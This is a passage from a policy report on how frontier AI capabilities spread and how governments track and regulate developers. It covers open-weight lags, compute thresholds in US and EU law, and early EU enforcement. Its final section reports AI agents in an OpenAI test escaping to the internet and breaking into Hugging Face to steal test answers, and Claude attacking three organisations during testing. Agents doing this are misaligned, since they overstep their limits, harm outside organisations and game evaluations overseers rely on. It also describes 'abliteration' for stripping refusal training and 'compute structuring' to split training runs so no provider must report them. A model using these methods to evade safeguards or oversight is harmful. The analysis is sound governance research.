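### Chinese models as a group

Chinese and open-weight models are overlapping groups, and people often treat the lag of one as the lag of the other. Some Chinese models are closed, and American companies have released open-weight models.

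Every model that led Epoch AI's capabilities index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14 months. Open-weight models trailed by an average of three months on the same index. Much of the difference probably comes from the early years, when the best open-weight models included American ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was 71 days behind when it was released in July 2024.

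Since then, the leading open-weight models and the leading Chinese models have largely become the same models. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the open-weight frontier. By December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of Ergo, the best American one, by Raschka's measure.

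Keeping a model closed hasn't given Chinese companies an obvious advantage over their open-weight rivals. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through the company's own service, scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index. GLM-5.1, which Z.ai released openly a week later, scored 149.9.

### Models that run at home

The strongest open-weight models are too big for a personal computer. Even when compressed to half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, as much memory as 44 of Nvidia's best gaming cards combined. Most people who want to run K3 have to use a hosting company or rent servers, and the hosting and server companies can at least see who their customers are.

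In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best in the world had been 6 to 12 months earlier. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 75% for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

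The wait may also be longer for the skills that agents need. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one gaming graphics card by late 2027, and called the forecast conservative. By CAISI's comparison, that would be about two years after GPT-5.2. At that point, neither chip export rules nor a hosting company could prevent a user from running the model.

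### What release makes permanent

Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. If users then find a way around the safeguards, the developer can't ban their accounts, withdraw the model or add a filter. AISI notes that the developer also can't monitor copies on private machines.

Users can also undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, as researchers did cheaply with Llama 2 Chat. One technique, *abliteration*, finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to remove it. Some users don't need to do this. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tests where CAISI asked it to build working attacks from known software flaws.

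Many people want open weights because of this same freedom. A hospital or a government can run the model without sending its data to anyone. A company can adapt the model to its work and know that the developer won't change or discontinue it. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, which AISI does in some of its safety research.

### Who releases weights, and whether they will continue

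Very few organisations can make an open-weight model that comes close to the frontier. The leading ones in 2026 were Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Amazon joined them in December. All are well-known companies with offices and investors. How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier therefore depends on these companies' decisions as well as on technology.

The lag can depend heavily on whether one company publishes a model's weights. Meta had been the main American supplier of open-weight models, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own service. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, a level that closed models had first reached 62 days earlier. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model released the day before Muse Spark, was about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the lag on that index would have fallen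 from eight months to two.

Followers have good commercial reasons to release weights. Customers who want the best closed model will usually go to a leader, but followers can offer a free model that customers run themselves, which the leaders don't. Open weights also let customers use a Chinese model without sending data to China, and let other companies supply the chips to run it. Amazon probably has a different motive, since it can make money renting out computers whichever model its customers run.

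Those reasons weaken as a developer catches up. Hosting companies can sell access to an open-weight model without paying to train it. One of them, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and was worth about $65 billion by July, though its revenue the year before was only $105 million. Its shareholders may eventually question its decision to give away its best product.

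Safety concerns have so far delayed a release without preventing it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai meanwhile shared the model with selected security partners, then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model. Two weeks is short next to a six-month lag, but the delay showed that a leading open-weight developer will take safety into account in its release decisions.

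OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills approach the best available. Anthropic's chief executive has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk", though he wants safety tests for all powerful models, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Both companies would benefit commercially if their free competitors disappeared. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights, argues that open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk don't yet cover open-weight models.

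Developers did not generally retreat from open release in 2026. Meta and Alibaba kept some of their best models closed, but Moonshot continued to publish its flagships and Amazon released its own. If the leading Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, the lag would grow by a day every day, and a few companies' decisions could lengthen it more than any plausible change in training costs. But the models they have already released would remain available, and the lag would shrink again if just one capable developer released its new models openly.

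## What outsiders can see of frontier development

To influence the companies that decide how fast capabilities spread, governments need to know who those companies are, know what they are training and using internally, and have some legal authority over them. The claim that frontier developers are visible conflates these three things. Outsiders can still name the leading developers and many of their large data centres, but they know less than they once did about the models in training. US and European governments also have little authority over the Chinese developers they can name.

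### Finding the data centres

Frontier developers are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, enough to supply roughly 1.5 million American homes, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts find AI data centres and estimate their computing power. They start with news reports, company announcements and permits, then study satellite photographs. From above, a data centre looks like a warehouse with rows of cooling fans, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation. The generators usually run on diesel and need an air-quality permit, which gives their number and size. After reading that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts searched for newly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

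The cooling equipment helps reveal how much computing a site can do, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

computing power supply = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Dividing the result by the power per chip gives the number of chips, as in the estimate for OpenAI's fleet. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, within 1% of the capacity in a permit. They expect 80% of their estimates of computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. However, the method gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin until the analysts realised they had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. It doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no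 obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Estimates of a site's computing capacity based on its power also depend on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts for computing and the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. An analyst who assumed the site used H100s, rather than Huawei's less efficient chips, would have estimated 117,000.

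By 3 December 2026 the database covered about 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. Most of the rest isn't necessarily secret, because the analysts concentrate on the United States, leave out most sites that opened before 2024, and say they can miss sites below 100 megawatts. But a three-month training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 55 megawatts with H100s, before cooling, and perhaps 36 with Nvidia's newer GB200s. Satellite images are therefore good for finding a frontier developer's computing fleet but much less useful for finding a single large training run.

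Satellite images don't show who is renting a data center. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and the contract for any particular building is often secret. Financial filings and leaked accounts help outsiders estimate a company's total compute, but only OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity year by year. Public knowledge of the buildings depends heavily on Epoch AI. The consultancy SemiAnalysis has a similar satellite-based model but sells it to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

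### What developers stopped disclosing

OpenAI had stopped describing its models' size and training by the time it released GPT-4 in 2023, and its main rivals have followed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts, training data sizes and training times for several of their most compute-intensive models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years, probably because the developers of larger models don't report those models' counts.

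*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how many of 100 items they disclosed. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. That exaggerates the decline, because 55 of the items were new, only nine were unchanged and several companies were in the index for the first time. The nine items about compute, such as the hardware, the energy and the number of operations in the final training run, are better evidence because they stayed largely the same.

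| Compute items disclosed, out of 9 | Companies |
|---|---|
| 9 | IBM, Writer |
| 4 | DeepSeek |
| 2 | AI21 Labs, Meta |
| 1 | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI |
| 0 | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI |

Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute for their final runs. Each spent $10 million or less on its model, so neither is near the frontier. Some companies now disclose less than they used to. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure a year later. Fourteen companies submitted reports on themselves in 2024 and seven in 2025, when Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies keep the details of their compute private because they see their investment in it as a competitive advantage.

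When a developer discloses too little for any other method, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. That is reasonable for drawing a historical trend, but a regulator can't use the estimate to predict what the model can do, because the estimate is itself based on how well the model performed.

The largest training run Epoch AI has identified is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, but Epoch counts only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power that year. Either the leading firms chose not to make their final training runs much larger, or they made them much larger and outsiders couldn't tell. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which favours the first possibility. But it volunteered this in December, after most of those models had come out, and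 gave no figure for the largest.

Knowing a developer's total compute isn't enough to tell how large its training runs are. A three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 43,000 H100s. At that rate, OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have carried out a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers. If final training runs took a tenth of the rest, as Denain and Wu found for 2024, they used one-twentieth of the fleet, which is enough for a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An outsider who knew the exact size of the fleet would still have a twentyfold range for the size of the run.

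### Models that stay inside the company

Leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell, partly because of the ordinary delay between training and release. That delay was about seven months for GPT-4 and probably almost four months for Anthropic's Mythos.

The best public models gain about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If internal models improve at the same rate, a four-month release delay puts them four to five points ahead of what the public can test. A delay as long as GPT-4's would put them about eight points ahead. That is also the estimated gap between closed and open-weight models, which most of the debate about open weights concerns.

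Outsiders can't correct for the delay between development and release by adding a fixed number of months, because the delay depends on each company's plans. Six months without a release could mean that progress has slowed, that the company lacks the chips to serve a new model, or that it prefers to keep the model for internal use. The models a company does sell may also be smaller ones trained with the help of a larger one. Meta trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models partly on the outputs of a much bigger model, Behemoth, and the training compute of the released models excludes most of the compute used to train Behemoth.

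Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, describes how the hidden lead could grow quickly. A developer lets a model think for a long time about each problem, which improves its answers. It then trains a new model to produce those better answers without the long thinking, and repeats the process with the new model. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in this way. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself, using a search through possible moves to improve on its first choice of move, and then trained to match the search's results without searching. After 72 hours it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it played at about the level of a human professional even without the search.

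Unlike Go, most tasks have no clear winner. Ord says the method might stall quickly in language models, or work only in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. But a company could go through many rounds without a public release, while its customers used an older model and officials based policy on it. Ord therefore wants developers to disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans. Some laboratories now let evaluators see part of this information, but the public still can't.

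### Why training compute reveals less

Even if a developer published its training compute, the figure would be a weaker guide to the model's abilities than it was when governments first wrote rules around it. Pretraining then took 90 to 99% of the total, and more of it reliably produced a better model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, explains what changed.

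OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was probably GPT-4o with additional reinforcement learning. The extra training likely took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Yet scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI thinks that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. Simply adding up FLOP gives both kinds of training equal weight.

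The usual total for training compute also leaves out work that improves a model indirectly. Microsoft trained phi-4 on text generated by GPT-4o, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4. Developers also train separate models to grade answers during reinforcement learning, and the total leaves out that compute too.

Part of o1's improvement came from thinking longer when it answered, which requires *inference compute*, the compute used to run a model. Ord gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two, based on studies of how one can substitute for the other:

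effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would gain the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in training compute. It would perform like a model trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP, but its actual training compute would be far below any threshold meant for frontier models.

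Using that much inference would be prohibitively expensive for every question but affordable for a few. By Ord's rough numbers, a model with a trillion parameters takes about 10²⁵ operations to train and 10¹⁵ to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. With 10,000 times as much inference, the answer would take 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the number used in training. Someone could do this for their most important problem, and nobody monitoring the data centre's power use would notice.

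The rule has limits. Many methods of using extra inference stop helping after a while, and a model from the GPT-4 era couldn't do much with 100,000 times the usual compute. Longer thinking helps most when a person would also need a long time or when a computer can check the answer, and less when a question depends on remembering a fact. Still, OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model without reaching a plateau.

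Researchers disagree about what this means for open-weight models. Ord expects them to become less dangerous, because a user who downloads one must also pay for the inference. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that extra inference lets smaller models imitate larger ones, so a criminal may be able to use an open-weight model and avoid the safeguards on a closed one. Ord's point holds for anyone who wants to run thousands of copies, but the second argument is stronger for an attacker with a few valuable targets, particularly since AISI found that each attempt costs much less with an open-weight model.

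Pretraining kept producing worthwhile gains beyond about the size of GPT-4, although news reports suggested otherwise when Ord wrote. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. Developers have therefore improved their models through pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference together, and outsiders can't tell from a product how much each contributed.

GPT-5's name could mislead outsiders about how much compute went into training it. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100 times with each numbered generation, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5. The news site Transformer explains that companies lacked enough compute, especially in one place, to enlarge pretraining while running experiments and serving customers. OpenAI could release a better reasoning model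 sooner by using less compute for pretraining. An observer who tracked only the largest training runs would have missed this advance at the frontier.

Training compute is still a useful measure. Developers decide roughly how much to use before a run begins, an auditor can check the figure afterwards, and it is comparable across companies. Epoch AI still expects frontier capabilities to appear mostly among the developers that use the most compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a growing view among governance researchers that training compute is useful for choosing which models to examine, but not enough by itself.

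### Known firms beyond legal reach

Outsiders often know more about how Chinese developers train their models than about how American ones do. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish technical reports with parameter and token counts, from which anyone can estimate the pretraining compute. In Wan and colleagues' index, DeepSeek disclosed more about compute than any American frontier developer. Z.ai is also a listed company and publishes its accounts.

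Knowing about Chinese developers gives Washington and Brussels little power over them. A US agency can't send inspectors into a laboratory in Beijing or order it to stop a training run. American and European authorities can set conditions for selling a service in their own markets, and they can regulate the local companies that host Chinese models. These measures affect how a model is used only after it has been trained, and only the Chinese government has direct authority over the training.

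Voluntary requests don't work any better with some of these firms. Z.ai did not respond when Wan and colleagues asked it to take part in their index, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek submitted a report. Anthropic and xAI didn't submit reports either, but the US government could require those two to do so.

Anyone can buy a photograph of the Inner Mongolian data centre, but no American or European official has a right to ask what its chips are running. By raw computing power, they could in principle complete nearly two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months.

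### Training spread over many places

A developer could also try to avoid notice by dividing a training run among many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two practices that people often confuse. In *distributed* training, one organisation coordinates chips that it owns or rents in several data centres far apart. In *decentralised* training, volunteers or small companies contribute chips over the internet, and ideally nobody is in charge.

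A developer can train one model across several sites by giving each site a copy of the model and a different part of the data. Each site trains its copy, and the sites then combine their changes to keep the copies consistent. Ordinarily they do this after every small step, which requires extremely fast connections. Newer methods let each site work alone for much longer and can reduce the communication by a factor of about 500. During the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters from the start-up Prime Intellect, chips on different continents synchronised only once every 38 minutes. If each site sends one byte per parameter, that is 10 gigabytes every 38 minutes, or an average of 35 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

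Up to mid-2025, the largest decentralised pretraining runs, by the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research, produced models of about 10 billion parameters. These did worse on tests than ordinary models of similar size, though their developers mainly wanted to show that the method worked. Training a model of that size would take only about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fiftieth of 10²⁶, even with the 28.5 trillion tokens that Z.ai used for GLM-5. No one had achieved full decentralisation, since some organisation still coordinated the work.

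Large companies had gone much further with distributed training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. They did this mostly to get enough electricity. The largest runs already needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and forecasts for 2030 reached five gigawatts, which few places can supply to one site. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the technique to help the leaders most, by removing a limit on their growth. It lets a company spread its chips across sites but doesn't reduce how many a run needs. The leaders can also adopt any improvement that a start-up invents, and they can afford chips with the fastest memory, which accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

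Because the leading firms use several sites, outsiders find it harder to judge a training run by the size of the largest building. Inference is even easier to spread out than training. But the same company is still doing the work, with the same chip orders and electricity contracts.

Smaller developers who want to escape oversight could use the technique for what Kryś and colleagues call *compute structuring*, which means splitting a large run into pieces and renting chips for each from a different cloud provider, so that no provider sees a workload big enough to report. Providers could look for the data the pieces have to exchange, but only if they compared records, and a developer could delay some of the exchanges to disguise the pattern. Kryś and colleagues don't know how likely anyone is to try this, but they are more confident that it has become easier.

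Decentralised training could also help capabilities spread if companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing weights. It is especially suited to the later stages of training, which need less communication than pretraining. Volunteers could therefore work together to improve an existing open-weight model. Volunteers have already pooled hardware on a large scale for Folding@home, a protein-simulation project that had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. However, AI training is a very different kind of work, and many of those processors would be poorly suited to it.

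A decentralised training network would have no data centre to photograph and no company to question. If one participant left, the others could reorganise and continue, so to stop the run, a government would have to find a large share of the participants. The network would probably be well behind the frontier, since matching OpenAI in secret would take the equivalent of more than a million H100s. Matching what the leaders could do a few years earlier takes far less computing power, and a network could do that unnoticed.

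## Rules triggered by training compute

A government has to choose which models to examine for danger, preferably before anyone builds them. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it begins, but they often learn what a model can do only after training it, or after customers have started using it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives this as the reason for regulating by training compute, while conceding that regulating by capability would be more direct.

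A compute threshold is a first filter that is easy to apply. Developers whose models cross it must report the model, test it or publish safety plans, though crossing it doesn't mean the model is dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk", because compute is a rough guide to capability, which is a rough guide to risk. The paper recommends using compute thresholds to select models for scrutiny and some precautionary measures, but not to make high-stakes decisions.

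A compute threshold keeps the burden of regulation low only if few models exceed it. Belfield expected that only a few companies would be capable of frontier training runs, once or twice a year, and that international rules could focus on the biggest five to ten firms. Any firm that could pay for such a run could easily pay for the paperwork. Belfield also expected governments to raise the threshold over time, and accepted that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, as they have.

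### The main thresholds and their status

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to notify the US government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share their security measures and safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A month later xAI released Grok 3, the first model on the market to pass that threshold, according to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The order also covered planned runs, so officials may have had early notice of some before it was revoked. The revocation also ended the order's lower threshold for biological models, and later laws have no equivalent.

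The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The threshold applies to cumulative training compute, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that lighter duties on documentation and copyright start at 10²³ FLOP. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), dates the rules for general-purpose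 models to August 2025 and their enforcement to 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, combines a compute test with a revenue test. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a "large frontier developer" as a developer of such models that had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. They must publish a report on each frontier model they release and a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer that meets only the compute test must publish a shorter report, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

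New York's RAISE Act originally covered large models with a compute cost of at least $100 million and, separately, distilled models that cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks alarm about DeepSeek R1 probably prompted the clause on distillation. The clause might well have missed R1, because DeepSeek made it mainly by reinforcement learning on its own base model. New York dropped both provisions in March 2026 and adopted California's language. Illinois has since enacted a law that uses the same definition but also requires outside evaluation.

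| Rule | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the AI Office | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53, most duties | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
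| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Enacted; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Enacted in 2026 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | $100 million on compute in a year and $5 million on one model | Still a bill in mid-2026 |

The state laws may not last in their current form. The Trump administration set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court and has asked Congress for a national law that overrides them. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives uses California's definition.

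### Three models below the line

DeepSeek's V3 shows how a nearly state-of-the-art model can escape. It uses 37 billion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V3's training compute is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Adding the compute that turned V3 into R1 brings the total to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, well below both thresholds. An estimate for V3 would exceed the EU threshold only if it wrongly included the model's inactive parameters.

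The same calculation works for two of the leading open-weight models of 2026, although it assumes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was trained on as many tokens as Kimi K2.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute | Share of EU threshold | Share of US state threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 68% | 7% |
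| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion (assumed) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97% | 10% |

K3 is probably above the EU threshold. It would cross at 16 trillion tokens, only 3% more than the assumed figure, and reinforcement learning also counts towards the total. GLM-5.3 would cross only if Z.ai had used nearly half as much compute on later training as on pretraining, and Z.ai hasn't disclosed enough to show whether it did.

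Crossing the AI Act's compute threshold matters more for an open-weight model, because the Act exempts models under free licences from some basic duties unless they pose a systemic risk. None of the three models comes near the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Moonshot would have to train K3 on about 160 trillion tokens to reach it in pretraining.

### The case against counting FLOP

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker called the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small new models often outperform larger, older ones, and researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker also found little justification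 for the specific numbers governments had chosen. Maldonado also finds no strong technical basis for the current definitions.

Mertens and colleagues found a 61-fold spread in developers' efficiency, much wider than the tenfold difference between the EU and American thresholds. This supports Hooker's argument about individual models. Compute is a better guide to which firms are likely to lead than to how capable any one model is.

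Maldonado also objects that fixed thresholds will catch too many models. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in Biden's order, by 2027. No model exceeded it when the order was issued. For the EU's lower threshold, Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models by the end of 2026. Developers have to produce risk assessments and reports for each model above a threshold, and regulators have to read them, even if better models have long since overtaken it.

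Developers can reach high capability without crossing the compute threshold. Besides distillation, Maldonado lists pruning, which removes parameters from a finished model, and sparse upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts without training it from scratch. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines such techniques as ways around the law, including fine-tuning, reusing existing models and using more inference compute. It recommends strengthening thresholds rather than abandoning them, since they can still identify potentially dangerous systems early.

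Counting more kinds of compute may not help much. The AI Act's recitals include synthetic data generation in a model's total, so a developer should count the compute used to write the answers its model learns from. Suppose a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters writes 100 billion tokens. At about two operations per parameter for each token, that takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2% of the EU threshold. The answers are valuable because of the teacher's training, which another company may have paid for.

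A FLOP total also understates how much reinforcement learning improved reasoning models such as o1, even when a rule counts that training, as California's does. Neither the EU nor the American thresholds count the compute customers use to run a model.

### Two complaints that need opposite remedies

Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that a filter doesn't need to be precise. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argued that compute was the most suitable measure available for an initial filter, since developers can calculate it early and outsiders can verify it. They wanted regulators to follow the filter with tests of the model and use the results to decide what precautions the developer must take. They also expected regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures.

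This is a better answer to the complaint about harmless models than to the one about dangerous models that the filter misses. The developer of a harmless model that is wrongly caught wastes some time on an evaluation, but if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody may ever carry out the evaluation that would correct the mistake. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, in 2024, he warned that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous.

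Regulators can change the threshold, but the two complaints call for opposite changes. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, regulators must raise the threshold at the same rate to catch only the leading few. But they must lower it as methods improve if they want to catch every model with a certain dangerous skill. At the estimated threefold to tenfold progress a year, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when Grok 3 came out would need a tenth of that one to two years later. Lowering the threshold that quickly would soon bring in universities and small start-ups, and it would no longer be cheap to apply.

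Maldonado prefers the first approach, in which Congress would tell CAISI to define the frontier by dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly. The EU already does part of this, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission can also amend the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law. An official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said that many models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. The official said the EU should adjust the threshold and supplement it with measures of capability. California's procedure is slower. The state's technology department recommends changes every year, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, but only the legislature can change the definition.

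A definition relative to the frontier works badly for dangers that don't require the best system, because last year's frontier model stops meeting the definition but remains just as useful to an attacker.

### Regulating the firm instead of the model

A law can also cover developers based on their size or spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), partly because many of the risks depend on how a company conducts research and uses its own models, rather than on the properties of one released product. An accountant can check a company's spending, and the total doesn't shrink just because the company finds a more efficient way to train.

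Michigan's bill comes closest to this approach. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* points out that the bill has no compute threshold. CSIS suspects that the bill's $5 million minimum for a single model is meant to catch DeepSeek R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million. But a developer must also have spent $100 million over a year to be covered, so the bill would miss DeepSeek if the rough estimate of $25 million to $58 million for its research computing is right. Z.ai, which spent $216 million in the year to June 2025, would probably meet the test, though it is unclear whether Michigan could enforce the bill's rules against a company in Beijing.

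Most of the duties in California's law apply only to developers that exceed both 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and $500 million in revenue. A rich company with efficient models can therefore avoid those duties, and so can a small company with an enormous model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports the worry that developers will stay just below the compute threshold or arrange their businesses to keep revenue under the limit. The leading firms' revenue is now far too high for them to do the latter. Staying under the compute threshold is easier, and better algorithms could bring a developer below it even if the developer isn't trying to avoid the law.

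A law that applied to any company above a certain level of AI spending would cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic without anyone having to measure the compute used in their training runs. It would still miss companies that follow them on small budgets. To cover those companies, a regulator would need to test finished models and have some way to make the developers cooperate.

### The first attempts at enforcement

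On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about 40 minutes of that revenue.

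Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models got more questions, about their extra duties, so the compute threshold was already separating companies as intended. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, didn't name the recipients.

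By then the Commission had a specific problem to investigate. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

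In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the attacks had affected organisations in the EU. It had taken no further formal step by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, but was officially still assessing the replies.

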